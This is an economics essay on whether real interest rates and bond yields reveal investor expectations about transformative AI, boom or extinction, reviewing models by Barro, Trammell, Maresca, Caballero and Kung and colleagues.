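Correcting a price also takes research, and Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that prices cannot reflect all available information if it is costly to gather. If they did, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay. In their model, some traders buy information and the rest try to infer it from prices. As more traders buy it, prices reveal more and the advantage of being informed shrinks until it only just covers the cost. Prices therefore contain less information about questions that are expensive to study or that offer little reward for a correct answer.

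Analysts may have little financial incentive to estimate the chance of extinction. A reader commenting on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* observed that analysts earn money by finding shares that will rise or fall, and that none is paid to work out whether the world has a 1% or 10% chance of ending so that clients can decide whether to spend their savings. The reader expected share prices to be efficient relative to one another but saw no reason to expect the same of interest rates.

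But a lender who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% rather than 1% should want almost one percentage point more a year on a ten-year bond, and bond traders pursue much smaller gains than that. The reward is small only if other lenders are unlikely to reach the same conclusion while the trader holds her position, so this argument also depends on how soon others will be persuaded.

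Early critics doubted that traders had thought about transformative AI at all. That was more plausible in January 2023 than it is now. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower AI development, GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening, just wait* asked how investors should price a threat to humanity's survival. The editorial cited one researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. It then advised bond investors to worry first about government borrowing, oil prices, inflation and recession. Its readers had heard of the danger, but the editorial did not encourage them to study it.

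### Cowen's challenge

Cowen thinks people who predict an AI catastrophe should be able to show trades that would profit from it. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), a Marginal Revolution post, he described a debate in which several of them told him the end would come as a complete surprise. Cowen replied that if markets will not fall even partly in advance, no future event or argument will persuade even a few more investors, so people who say this are predicting that their own ideas will stop spreading. He asked why they should hold a view so firmly if another twenty years of evidence would not persuade anyone else.

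In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), Cowen proposed that worried people keep their ordinary investments and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that are far out of the money. A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a fixed date. If that price is far below today's, the option costs little and pays only after a crash. The buyer can lose no more than she paid, which makes this safer than short selling. Cowen expects most bad scenarios to include periods of great alarm before the end, and the options could be sold at a profit during those periods.

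He was responding to the science writer Tom Chivers, who expected AI to boost the economy enormously but saw some risk that it would kill everyone. Betting against the market would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), the journalist Matthew Yglesias reported the same attitude among people worried about AI safety. He found that their investment advice had mostly been optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that some recommended options that pay if the whole stock market rises rapidly. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* lists buying Nvidia shares among the usual answers to Cowen's question. Cowen does not accept that answer, because people can own shares and do well from them even if they are wrong about AI. He thinks a person's bets against the market reveal much more.

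Chivers and Yglesias give a good reason for not betting against shares, but it does not apply to long-term bonds, which should lose value whether investors come to expect a boom or extinction. However, in the alarming periods that Cowen describes, frightened investors might buy government bonds for safety, and a short seller would lose money just as more investors came to share her worries.

Cowen answered further objections in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026). One critic had told him that AI systems would already control all infrastructure by the time any humans started worrying about a takeover. Cowen replied that the critic was already worried, and that other people would notice too if warning signs such as cyberattacks multiplied. He said that people who did not know when the crisis would come could keep buying short-dated options. If the world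 ended without warning, someone who had paid for the options out of savings would not have consumed any less.

This last reply is unconvincing, because a person who expects the world to end has reason to spend those savings on herself. The cost of waiting also adds up. Someone who spends $10,000 a year on options and sees the crash in the tenth year needs the last set to return more than ten times its price to profit. One blogger who tried to follow Cowen's advice looked for an investment that would last up to twenty years, cost little each year and pay out whenever a crisis came, but found none in ordinary markets.

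Cowen's argument about persuasion is harder to answer. It requires only that believers convince enough investors to move prices before the end. A believer can reply that the decisive evidence will come too late, which Cowen admits is not strictly self-contradictory. But that reply is a specific prediction about how AI will develop, and many people who fear AI do not make it. Those who expect years of worsening accidents before a catastrophe have little excuse for ignoring his advice, apart from the price of the options and the chance that AI profits will keep share prices rising throughout.

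### Insurance against an AI catastrophe

*The Economist* responded to Cowen in September 2026 with an article that the Hindustan Times also ran, under the title *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*. The article agrees that investors can trade on the milder dangers. Fear of AI-assisted hacking had helped push the share price of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to more than double its level six months earlier and nearly 200 times its expected annual earnings. A pessimist could also buy credit-default swaps on regional banks that might be vulnerable to hackers. These contracts pay out if the borrower defaults.

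Insurance would be the natural protection against larger losses, but little is available. In 2026, Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, released a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims. Several large insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude such risks. A few start-ups are trying to offer cover, but they are tiny compared with the possible losses. According to the article, cover is scarce because insurers need probabilities, and the evidence on AI is too new and too thin to supply them.

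Even with better data for calculating the premium, an insurance policy against extinction would be worthless, because the insurer would not survive to pay the claim.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands a bet that pays at the moment of extinction. The article is less persuasive about the bet Cowen asked for, which would pay on the way to extinction. However, the lack of insurance does remove a source of evidence. If insurers sold large policies against AI disasters short of extinction, the premiums would indicate the market's estimate of their likelihood, and nobody would have to infer it from bond yields.

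### Two meanings of market efficiency

Both sides can accept that markets are efficient in Cochrane's sense, which is that prices are unpredictable. Suppose bond yields were certain to remain ordinary until one week before transformative AI arrived. A trader who knew the date could not make money from higher yields until that week. The market would pass the usual tests of efficiency for decades, even though its prices would contain no information about AI.

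Chow and colleagues must assume a stronger kind of efficiency, in which long-term yields reflect the judgment of the best-informed people about an event that may be decades away. This requires those people either to control a great deal of money or to expect to convince others in time. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the second condition when they say that a believer who refuses to bet on rising rates must expect both an overnight takeover by AI and a market that is very slow to recognise the danger. The best available evidence on the market's speed is how far in advance investors priced other unprecedented events.

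The critics must assume that believers cannot borrow much, that they remain a financial minority, and that other investors change their minds too late for the profit to be useful. These assumptions are most plausible for a sudden extinction with no agreed warning signs. They are much less plausible for an economic boom, because growth would probably pass 5% and then 10% on its way to 30%, and investors would see it in company profits and national statistics. Low real rates are therefore better evidence that investors do not expect a boom than that well-informed people see little risk of a sudden catastrophe.

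## The case that uncertainty, disasters and new goods keep safe rates low

Even investors who believe in transformative AI and can easily trade on that belief might buy government bonds at ordinary yields. The simple Ramsey rule assumes that everyone knows how fast consumption will grow, and that people always value an extra dollar less as they get richer. AI could make both assumptions false. People might not know whether they will end up richer or poorer, and new goods might be so desirable that even rich people want more money to buy them.

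### How uncertainty lowers the rate

A saver who doesn't know what she will earn next year has more reason to prepare for a bad year than a good one, because a dollar helps her more when she is poor. Suppose γ is 2 and her consumption will either rise by 12.7% or fall by 7.7%, with equal probability. Ignoring time preference, an extra dollar next year is worth 79 cents today in the good case and $1.17 in the bad one, or 98 cents on average. If she were sure of 2% growth, it would be worth 96 cents. The uncertainty makes her willing to lend at a rate about two percentage points lower.

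Economists call this precautionary saving. Chow and colleagues give the version of the Ramsey rule that includes it, for the case where consumption growth follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²s²

The new symbol, s, is the standard deviation of yearly consumption growth, which measures how widely growth varies around g. With γ = 2, the last term is 2s². A spread of 2% takes less than a tenth of a point off the real rate, and a spread of 10% takes off two points. One extra point of expected growth adds two points when γ is 2, so raising the spread from 2% to 10% cancels it almost exactly. (On a logarithmic scale g is the growth of the median outcome. If the ordinary average stays fixed instead, the deduction is 3s², or three points at a spread of 10%.)

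A spread of 10% is very large. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) puts the spread at 1.7% for American consumption per person from 1954 to 2004, and at 9% for German output per person from 1890 to 2004, a period with two world wars.

Uncertainty about AI might lower safe rates more than these yearly figures suggest, because it concerns growth over decades. Good and bad years partly cancel out over the life of a long bond, but a mistake about the average growth rate compounds. If investors are unsure of average growth over the next thirty years, with a spread of 2%, the thirty-year rate falls by 2.4 percentage points. Independent yearly shocks with the same spread would lower it by 0.08 points.

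But the bell curve's uncertainty lowers the safe rate because growth might turn out low. Suppose investors see an even chance of thirty years of 2% growth or thirty years of 30% growth. Despite this uncertainty, with γ = 2 and time preference of 1%, the thirty-year rate would be a little over 7%, up from about 5% if 2% growth were certain. More generally, Chow and colleagues say that news raising consumption in some futures and lowering it in none must raise the real rate. Uncertainty about AI can therefore keep rates down only if investors think AI might leave people poorer than they would have been without it.

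There is little direct evidence that uncertainty, disasters and new goods keep safe rates low. Andrews and Farboodi studied falls in bond yields around the release of new AI models. They used a simplified model to separate the possible causes and found that changes in uncertainty about consumption seemed to play little part.

### Disasters that people survive

The risk of a catastrophe lowers safe rates if people would survive it, but raises them if it would kill everybody. The Harvard economist Robert Barro modeled both risks together in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium* (2005). In an economic disaster such as the Great Depression, output collapses but governments still pay their debts. A bond is worth most to its owner then, because she is poor and still gets paid. Barro's examples of the end of the world are all-out nuclear war and an asteroid collision, which would make bonds worthless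 because nobody would be left to be paid.

If p is the yearly chance of a disaster that destroys a share b of consumption, and h is the yearly chance of extinction, the two risks change the safe rate by approximately

h − p × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

If a disaster cuts consumption by 40% and γ = 2, an extra dollar becomes worth 1/0.6², or 2.78 times as much. A payment from a bond that still pays is therefore worth 178% more to its owner than in an ordinary year. If the disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, the safe rate falls by 2% of 178%, or about 3.6 points. By contrast, a 2% yearly chance of extinction raises the safe rate by 2 points.

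On these numbers, an investor who sees a 2% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe should demand a higher rate only if extinction makes up more than 64% of that risk. This threshold is 1 − (1 − b)^γ, so it rises with γ and with b, the size of the survivable disaster.

| Consumption lost in the survivable disaster | Extinction's break-even share of the risk, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 49% |
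| 40% | 40% | 64% | 78% |
| 60% | 60% | 84% | 94% |

This makes it hard to infer fear of AI from bond yields. Many people who worry about AI worry about wars, pandemics and sabotaged power grids as well as extinction. If investors came to share all these worries, safe rates could fall.

Only large disasters have much effect. In Barro's 2005 calculations, where γ is 3, a 1% yearly chance of losing half of all output cuts the safe rate from 9.3% to 2.6%, while the same chance of losing a quarter cuts it only to 8%. Barro built the model to explain why government bills have paid so much less than shares, which the ordinary theory can explain only by assuming implausibly cautious investors. He also suggested that fear of disaster might explain why real rates in the United States were low during major wars.

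For the 2006 version, he counted 60 episodes across 35 countries in the twentieth century in which output per person fell by 15% or more, excluding the slumps that followed wars. That is a chance of about 1.7% per country per year. The losses ranged from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%. Investors presumably allow for this history already, so AI would lower safe rates only by adding to the risk of disaster.

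Even "safe" assets can lose value in a disaster. In Barro's count, government bills earned an average of 7.5% a year after inflation during the Great Depression in the eight countries with data. In the countries with data for the world wars, they lost an average of 9% a year in the first and 18% in the second, mostly because prices soared. Barro treats this as partial default. He assumes that a disaster has a 40% chance of causing a default, in which bills lose the same share of their value as the economy loses of its output. This shrinks the fall in the safe rate in the example above from 3.6 points to 2.7. If a default of that size were certain in every disaster, the fall would be 1.3 points, and a bond that lost 64% of its value would offer no protection on balance.

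Inflation-linked bonds should hold their value better than ordinary bonds in an inflationary disaster, as long as the government keeps its promise to adjust payments for inflation. But governments may not keep such promises. In the 1930s the United States cancelled the clauses in bond contracts that tied payments to gold, which Barro's papers mention as arguably a partial default.

Total default has the same effect on prices as the end of the world, because bondholders get nothing from their bonds in either case. If investors foresaw a takeover in which AI left humanity alive but did not honour existing property rights, they would demand higher rates, just as they would for extinction.

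The formula may exaggerate the effect of a survivable disaster on long-term rates, because in Barro's model growth resumes from the lower level of output and never makes up the loss. If an economy recovered within ten years, as several did after 1945, a thirty-year bond bought before the disaster would mature when its owner was no longer poor. The final payment would then be worth no more to her than usual, though the bond would still help her during the crisis if she could sell it at a good price.

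### Growth made of new products

Even a boom without any disaster might leave people eager to save. In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a medieval society whose only good is horses. Its richest members would soon run out of uses for another horse, and an economist living among them would conclude that the benefits of wealth diminish quickly. But a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else, because new kinds of goods have raised the limit on how well money can make a person live.

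In Trammell's model, people spread their spending evenly over all the products that exist. The value of an extra dollar depends on how much they already consume of each product, so it stays the same if consumption and the range of products both double. The Ramsey rule then becomes

r = ρ + γ(g − n)

where n is the growth rate of the product range. Only growth that gives people more of the same goods raises the interest rate. Scanlon (2019), in *New goods and asset prices*, reached a similar result by adding new product groups to a standard model of asset prices. They make future money more valuable, which encourages saving and lowers the safe rate.

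This would also help explain an old puzzle. People turn down risky investments as if extra money quickly lost its value to them, yet they save for a richer future as if it kept most of its value. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper by Trammell that reconciles the two. Someone who suddenly became rich today could spend the money only on today's limited range of goods, whereas someone rich in thirty years could also buy things that nobody can buy yet.

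In a January 2025 post, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker applied this idea to the paper by Chow and colleagues. He objected that an economy can grow either by producing more units from the same resources or by producing things that people could not previously consume at all. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. Decker argued that if goods kept their prices but improved greatly, a dollar would buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now, and people would save more. Falling interest rates and high saving could then be signs that AGI is coming.

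Better quality, as in his example, makes future money more valuable only if γ is below 1 or the improvement lets people do something they could not have done with any quantity of the old product. Suppose a television that is twice as good is only as useful as two old ones. Each dollar then buys twice as much television, but the owner also has twice as much already. With γ = 2, the extra buying power doubles the value of another dollar, but already having twice as much cuts that value to a quarter, so overall it halves. Trammell makes the same distinction with bread, where a loaf twice the usual size adds nothing new because anyone could already have bought two.

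Medicine that greatly lengthened life would pass this test. In the comments on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one reader guessed that longer lives would make extra money more valuable on balance. Another agreed that this could happen, but thought it would depend on the price and on how much more the second added century cost than the first.

In a September 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast, *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin called new goods one of the two or three best arguments against his thesis. He replied that faster growth has historically gone with higher interest rates, so past inventions have not been enough to reverse that pattern. He also said that people whose incomes grew by 30% a year would be so rich that they could probably afford life extension without having saved for it.

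His second reply depends on how long people would have to wait. If a household can spare $50,000 a year and that amount grows by 30% annually, it could pay for a $1 million treatment from a single year's spare income after about eleven and a half years. A household with enough savings could buy it immediately. An elderly couple might not live long enough to wait, so they would have an excellent reason to hold bonds now. A couple in their thirties could wait, and the price would probably fall in the meantime.

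Trammell's formula gives a more general test. The table assumes growth of 30% a year, γ = 2 and time preference of 1%.

| Yearly growth in the range of products | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 61% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 25% | 11% |
| 28% | 5% |
| 29% | 3% |

The number of products would have to grow by about 29% a year to keep the real rate near its March 2026 level of 2.75%. After a decade there would be roughly thirteen times as many, each different enough that more of one could not make up for the lack of another. If new products accounted for only half of the boom, the real rate would still be 31%.

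Past inventions do not strengthen the argument about new goods, because estimates of γ from historical growth and interest rates, such as those by Chow and colleagues, already reflect how rates responded to growth that included new products. Those estimates would still apply if AI brought new products in the same proportion. The argument holds only if AI shifts growth much further towards new kinds of goods than past inventions did, which Halperin considers extremely plausible. He knew of no definitive study that divides past growth into new products and larger quantities of old ones, so the size of the shift required is unknown.

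The argument is much stronger for a smaller boom. If growth rose from 3% to 5% and new kinds of products supplied the two extra points, the real rate would not change. Trammell's and Decker's point therefore weakens attempts to detect a modest AI boom more than it weakens the claim that investors do not expect 30% growth. It does not explain why rates would stay low if investors expected extinction.

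### Habits and shortsightedness

People may get used to being rich. Someone whose consumption tripled overnight might not know what to do with more money, but if it tripled over thirty years, she would develop more expensive tastes. Chow and colleagues cite research in which growth still raises real interest rates when people compare their consumption with their own past.

The link between growth and interest rates can be weaker still if people compare their consumption with others'. If people cared only about the gap in dollars between their own consumption and the average, a boom that raised everyone's consumption by the same amount would leave that gap unchanged. An extra dollar would be worth as much as before, so the boom would not affect the interest rate. That assumption is extreme. If people care instead about the ratio of their consumption to the average, then with γ = 2 each point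 of growth still adds one point to the real rate, half the usual amount. Fear of extinction raises rates under either assumption, because extinction would also kill the people they compare themselves with.

Shortsightedness is a weaker objection, because investors can push rates up even if households do not foresee a boom. If investors do not foresee one either, rates stay low but still accurately reflect investors' expectations.

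### Can 30% growth swamp these effects?

With γ = 2, raising growth from 2% to 30% with certainty adds 56 percentage points to the real interest rate. Ordinary uncertainty could offset that increase only if the standard deviation of yearly consumption growth reached about 53%, nearly six times the German figure for a period that included both world wars.

Investors are not certain of a boom, however, and a possible boom raises rates much less than a certain one. A 10% chance of a boom lowers the price of a thirty-year bond by at most 10%, which adds about a third of a percentage point to its yield. The effect of a possible disaster on the price has no such limit, because a disaster can multiply the value investors place on the bond's payment. With γ = 2, a 5.6% chance of being 40% poorer when the bond matures would cancel the effect of a 10% chance of a boom.

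In the 2023 model by Chow and colleagues, Cotra's forecast raised the thirty-year rate by about three percentage points. If γ is 2, a perceived chance of about 1.7% a year of a lasting 40% loss would cancel that rise. Disasters would then be roughly twice as frequent as in Barro's twentieth-century record, with larger losses than the average disaster in it. The chance of at least one within thirty years would be 40%. Someone who expects AI to upend the world might well believe this. With γ = 1, the value used in the 2023 model, the required chance is about 4.5% a year, which is much harder to believe.

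Low rates are harder to explain by disaster risk if timelines are short. In the model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 raised the rate by 13 percentage points. For disaster risk to offset that increase, investors with γ = 2 would have to believe there is a 7% chance every year of a lasting 40% loss, while still trusting the government to pay its debts.

In Barro's model, a greater risk of a survivable disaster also widens the gap between the expected returns on shares and on safe bonds, while a greater risk of extinction leaves the gap unchanged. A 1.7% yearly chance of a 40% loss would widen the gap by about 1.2 percentage points. Nobody can observe expected returns on shares directly, and the gap might widen less if investors thought AI companies would prosper in the disaster. But anyone who attributes low safe rates to investors' fear of a survivable AI catastrophe has to explain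 why those investors would hold ordinary shares without demanding a higher return.

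## The case that the distribution of gains and government debt pull safe rates down

The Ramsey rule uses a single growth rate for everybody. In an AI boom, the owners of AI companies might become very rich while wages stood still or fell, and people who expected to lose out would have good reason to save. Three economic models from 2026 show how AI could raise growth and still lower government bond yields. The gains might bypass the households that buy safe bonds, the gains might go to people who save more as they get richer, or faster growth might make the US government a more reliable borrower. Andrews and Farboodi discuss all three as possible reasons why bond yields fell around the release of new AI models.

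### Why unequal gains are not enough

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer the objection about inequality by pointing out that bond prices reflect people's saving plans in proportion to their wealth, so a billionaire's plans count for far more than a cleaner's. If the rich expect to become much richer, they should want to spend more now, and their plans should dominate and push rates up.

This reply works in a simple case where owners can borrow from workers. Suppose each group has 100 units to consume this year. Next year workers will earn 98 and owners 124, so the economy grows by 11%. With γ = 1, time preference of 1% and no risk, owners borrow about 6 units from workers at 12% interest. Consumption then grows by 11% for both groups, and the interest rate is the same as the Ramsey rule gives when everyone shares equally in the boom.

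Now suppose that owners cannot borrow. Workers can then lend only to one another, and at 12% they would all want to save. The rate has to fall to about −1% before none of them wants to. Growth is the same in both cases, but the interest rate is 13 percentage points lower when owners cannot borrow. Unequal gains therefore lower the safe rate only if something stops the future rich from spending their gains early.

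### Households that own no shares

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which AI automates most human labour and only some people profit (Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* reprints the abstract of his paper). In the baseline, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe rate falls to near zero, compared with the 12% that the Ramsey rule gave for the same growth in the example above. The extra return that shares earn over safe bonds rises from 6% to over 20%.

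In Andrews and Farboodi's account, some households invest in risky assets such as shares, while others live mostly on wages and keep their savings in safe assets. Good news about AI raises the value of shares and shifts wealth towards their owners. The other households gain nothing from this, and their labour may lose value. They expect to consume less in future, so they try to save more and bid up the price of safe bonds. Total consumption can rise quickly while the consumption of the people who set the bond price falls. With γ = 2 and time preference of 1%, a household that expects its consumption to grow by 2% a year wants a real rate of 5%. If it expects its consumption to fall by 0.5% a year, it will accept a real rate of zero.

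The owners must also be unwilling or unable to borrow more at a safe rate near zero, or their borrowing would push the rate up. An owner who borrowed $100 at almost no interest and put it into shares would earn over $20 a year on average. She would hold back only if nobody would lend to her or if the shares were too risky for her to want more.

Limits on borrowing cannot be the whole explanation, because an owner who already holds government bonds can sell them without borrowing. Risk alone could be enough, but only if it were extreme. Suppose an owner with γ = 2 and time preference of 1% expects her consumption to grow by 15% a year. By the formula for precautionary saving, she would accept a safe rate of zero only if the standard deviation of her yearly consumption growth were about 39%, more than four times Barro's figure for Germany. The founder of an AI company might face that much uncertainty,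 since her fortune could multiply or vanish. A wealthy family with a broad mix of shares, bonds and property probably would not.

The reply about wealth therefore fails against Maresca's 2026 model only if the future rich own few bonds that they could sell, or face enormous risk. Both conditions might hold for some of them. The model's result is harder to believe if pension funds and rich families set the price of long-term government debt, because they own both shares and bonds.

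The effect is also small. According to the abstract, yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly. If that is right, yields would barely change even if investors were certain that AI was about to automate most work, so they are weak evidence for or against that expectation.

### A race to own wealth before AI arrives

A year earlier, Maresca had reached the opposite conclusion. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households expect AI to replace all human workers on an uncertain date, and productivity growth to jump from 1.8% to 30% a year. The wages that people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of this AI labour depends on how much capital it owns on the day the technology arrives:

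share of AI labour ∝ (household's capital ÷ average capital)^λ

If λ is 0, every household receives the same amount of AI labour, whatever it owns, and nobody loses income. This matches the part of Chow and colleagues' argument about growth. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital receives 10% more AI labour. A λ above 1 gives the richest households an even larger advantage.

Capital now earns an ordinary return while people wait and also determines who will own the AI workers. A bond earns only interest, so its interest rate has to exceed capital's ordinary return to attract buyers. With λ at 1, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without competition for AI labour.

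A rough calculation from the paper's values shows why the effect is so large. Before AI arrives, wages come to about 9.5 cents a year for every dollar of capital. A household that owns one extra dollar when AI arrives therefore gains about 9.5 cents of income in the first year, and more each year as the economy grows. With time preference of 1%, that income is worth around $9.50. A 1% chance that AI will arrive within the year thus makes a dollar of capital worth nearly ten cents more to its owner, and a lender would want nearly ten percentage points of extra interest to give that up.

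All the households in the model are alike, so they all save more and each ends up with the same share as before. The extra saving adds to the stock of capital, which pushes capital's productive return far below the rate on bonds. In the forum version, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, Maresca points out that the saving is not entirely wasted. People consume less at first, but the extra capital later lets them consume more than they otherwise would have, even if AI never arrives.

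The two papers have different conclusions about interest rates because their models differ in who can buy the assets that will gain from AI. In the 2025 model, everyone can, so a worker who fears for her wages buys capital, and bonds must offer a competitive return. In the 2026 model, the households that price safe bonds do not share in the gains on risky assets, so the same fear leads them to buy bonds.

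Reality lies somewhere in between. Anyone with a little money can buy a share index fund today, which favours a race to build up wealth. But an unlisted company might build the technology, and a worker with no savings cannot join the race. The 2025 model also makes an easily checked prediction that one-year rates will rise, whereas the ordinary theory predicts an effect mostly on long-term rates. Real short-term rates in 2026 were far below 10%, so either few people expected AI to arrive soon or people did not think that wealth would decide who owned it.

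The reply by Chow and colleagues holds without the race, but the race strengthens it. Everyone would rather own capital than lend, so rates rise even before people start to spend the wealth they expect.

### Rich households that save more

Rich people might also keep saving because they enjoy being wealthy. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, divides the economy into workers, who own no assets and spend their wages, and capitalists, who own all the assets. The capitalists value both consumption and wealth for its own sake, which reflects the well-supported finding that richer households save a larger share of their income.

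For the capitalists, the Ramsey rule with γ = 1 gains a new term:

r = ρ + g − θc

Here g is the growth of the capitalists' consumption, c is its level, and θ measures how much they care about wealth. A richer capitalist has a larger c, so she accepts a lower interest rate. When the economy stops changing, g is zero and capitalists spend exactly what they earn on their wealth W, so c = rW. Putting this into the rule gives

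r = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)

If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the real rate is 2%. If the capitalists' wealth then triples, the rate falls to 1%. If θ is zero, the rate stays at 4% however rich they become.

AI makes the capitalists richer without quickly using up good investments. Normally, each new machine earns less than the last because there are too few workers to operate it. AI capital does the work of people, so firms can add machines and AI labour together, and for a while the return on new capital does not fall. The income from AI labour goes to the capitalists, who become willing to accept a lower return as their wealth grows. The economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of capital. At the high level, the interest rate is lower and wages are higher, although workers receive a smaller share of total income.

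If the economy starts at the lower level, investors with accurate beliefs would never build enough capital to reach the higher one. Caballero therefore adds a period of excessive optimism, in which investors overestimate the return on AI capital, asset prices rise, and firms build more. If investors discover their mistake after the capital stock has passed a threshold, prices fall but the economy continues to the higher level. If they discover it before that, the economy returns to the lower level.

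The real interest rate rises during the boom because capitalists have to postpone consumption to pay for all the building and want a high return for doing so, as Caballero explains in the abstract of the latest version of his paper. In the January 2026 abstract, he emphasizes a later stage, when rising wealth lowers the return that capitalists require.

This order of events matters for a thirty-year bond, whose yield roughly reflects the average short-term rate over its term. Suppose the real rate would be 2.5% without AI. With AI, it would be 4.5% during the boom and 1% afterwards. If the boom lasts ten years, the thirty-year average is about 2.2%, so the bond's yield falls as soon as investors see the boom coming. If the boom lasts fifteen years, the average is 2.75% and the yield rises. Caballero interprets the fall in yields around AI model releases as news of a larger economy at the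 end of the boom, which works only if the boom is short compared with the bond's term.

During the boom in Caballero's model, the rich expect to consume more later, which raises the interest rate, as Chow and colleagues argue. Their argument stops applying only after the boom, when capitalists are very rich but no longer expect to become richer. The model describes a single move to a wealthier economy, with no growth afterwards, so it cannot explain low rates if investors expect growth of 30% a year to continue throughout the life of a bond. Caballero offers his numerical examples only as illustrations, so the model supports the direction of the effect but not any particular size.

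### A government that can pay its debts

Maresca and Caballero treat government bonds as completely safe, but *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) argues that AI could reduce the risk of lending to the US government by more than it raises the safe interest rate. This explanation can hold even if Chow and colleagues are right about how the rich behave.

A government repays its debt from primary surpluses, which are tax revenue minus all spending except interest. Faster growth increases revenue much more than spending. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than expected for ten years, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue. Mandatory spending, on programmes such as pensions and health care, would fall by only $43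 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect.

Revenue responds strongly because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending on health care for the elderly depends mainly on how many people reach 65. A new retiree's state pension depends on past wages, but later increases follow prices, so pensions catch up with a boom only as new retirees replace old ones. A 1% increase in GDP raises pension spending by about 0.25% over ten years and about 0.81% after thirty.

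Kung and colleagues then estimate what these surpluses are worth today. An extra 0.1 points of yearly productivity growth raises the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4% of its $32.1 trillion market value. An extra half point raises it by $6.5 trillion, and government debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

These estimates already allow for higher interest rates, on the assumption that the real rate rises in the long run by about one point for each extra point of growth, much as the Ramsey rule implies with γ = 1. If interest rates were kept fixed, the gain from 0.1 points of growth would be $2.5 trillion. The effect that Chow and colleagues describe therefore cancels only about half of the benefit to bondholders.

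The size of the effect on yields is less certain. The paper gives two estimates of how much an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would lower nominal yields: about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. A 4% rise in the price of the debt corresponds to a fall in yields of about 100 basis points if the debt's average duration is four years, and 70 if it is a little under six. Either estimate seems large for such a small change in growth. The paper also gives two very different figures for the response of tax revenue to GDP.

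Much also depends on events after 2055. The CBO forecasts continued deficits over the next thirty years, so the surpluses for that period are worth −$12.5 trillion today. The paper sets the value of all later surpluses at $44.6 trillion so that the total equals the market value of the debt. This assumes that investors expect the government to put its finances in order eventually, or to make bondholders bear the cost.

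The result depends on investors already regarding US debt as risky. A bank that has lent $100,000 against a house worth $1 million gains nothing when the house becomes more valuable, because it already expected full repayment. If the house is worth only $90,000, the bank gains a great deal from a rise in its value. Lustig (2026) argues in *America's Risky Debt* that the government is closer to the second borrower than officials admit. He notes that the premium investors pay for the safety of Treasury bonds has shrunk and that the bonds lose value on bad news about the budget.

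Kung and colleagues add that bondholders also gain from uncertainty about growth. Revenue rises slightly faster than GDP, so an unexpected boom adds more to the surpluses than an equally large slump removes. They value half a point of uncertainty in either direction at about $0.7 trillion. This part of the argument is doubtful because a bond never pays more than the government promised. Bondholders therefore cannot collect the whole gain from a boom, but they may suffer much of the loss from a slump.

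Taxpayers would probably claim the rest of the gain. The Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* warns that Congress might respond to large surpluses by cutting taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s. It also lists other ways the money could disappear: people might live longer and draw pensions for more years, displaced workers might need support, an AI arms race might increase defence spending, and average tax rates might fall if income moved from wages to capital. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found that government debt would level off as a share of the economy only in their most optimistic scenario, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment. AI still improved the public finances in the scenarios with heavy job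 losses, but by less.

Better public finances could lower yields enough to mask investors' belief in a modest boom, but not in transformative AI. Under the paper's own assumption, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would add 28 percentage points to the safe real rate. A more reliable government can reduce only the extra yield that investors demand for inflation and other risks. The entire yield on a thirty-year Treasury bond was about 5% in July 2026, so, short of severe deflation, that extra yield was far too small to offset a 28-point rise.

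None of these models explains why rates would stay low if investors feared extinction.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The explanations have different implications for other prices. The table shows what good news about AI should do if each model is right.

| Model | Yields on inflation-linked bonds | Gap between corporate and government yields | Cost of insurance against US default | Extra return expected on shares |
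|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maresca, 2026 | Fall slightly at all maturities | Probably widens for risky companies | No change | Rises sharply |
| Caballero | Depend on the length of the boom | No change | No change | No change |
| Kung and colleagues | Fall, but by less than ordinary yields | Widens as government debt becomes safer | Falls, if investors fear an outright default | No clear prediction |

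Inflation-linked Treasury bonds (TIPS) provide a test of the government-debt explanation. Kung and colleagues attribute about 39 of the 101 basis points in their larger estimate to lower expected inflation, which should not affect TIPS. They attribute another 44 to a smaller term premium and the remaining 17 to a higher convenience yield, the return investors give up because Treasury bonds are easy to sell or use as collateral. TIPS yields should therefore fall at most about 60% as much as ordinary Treasury yields.

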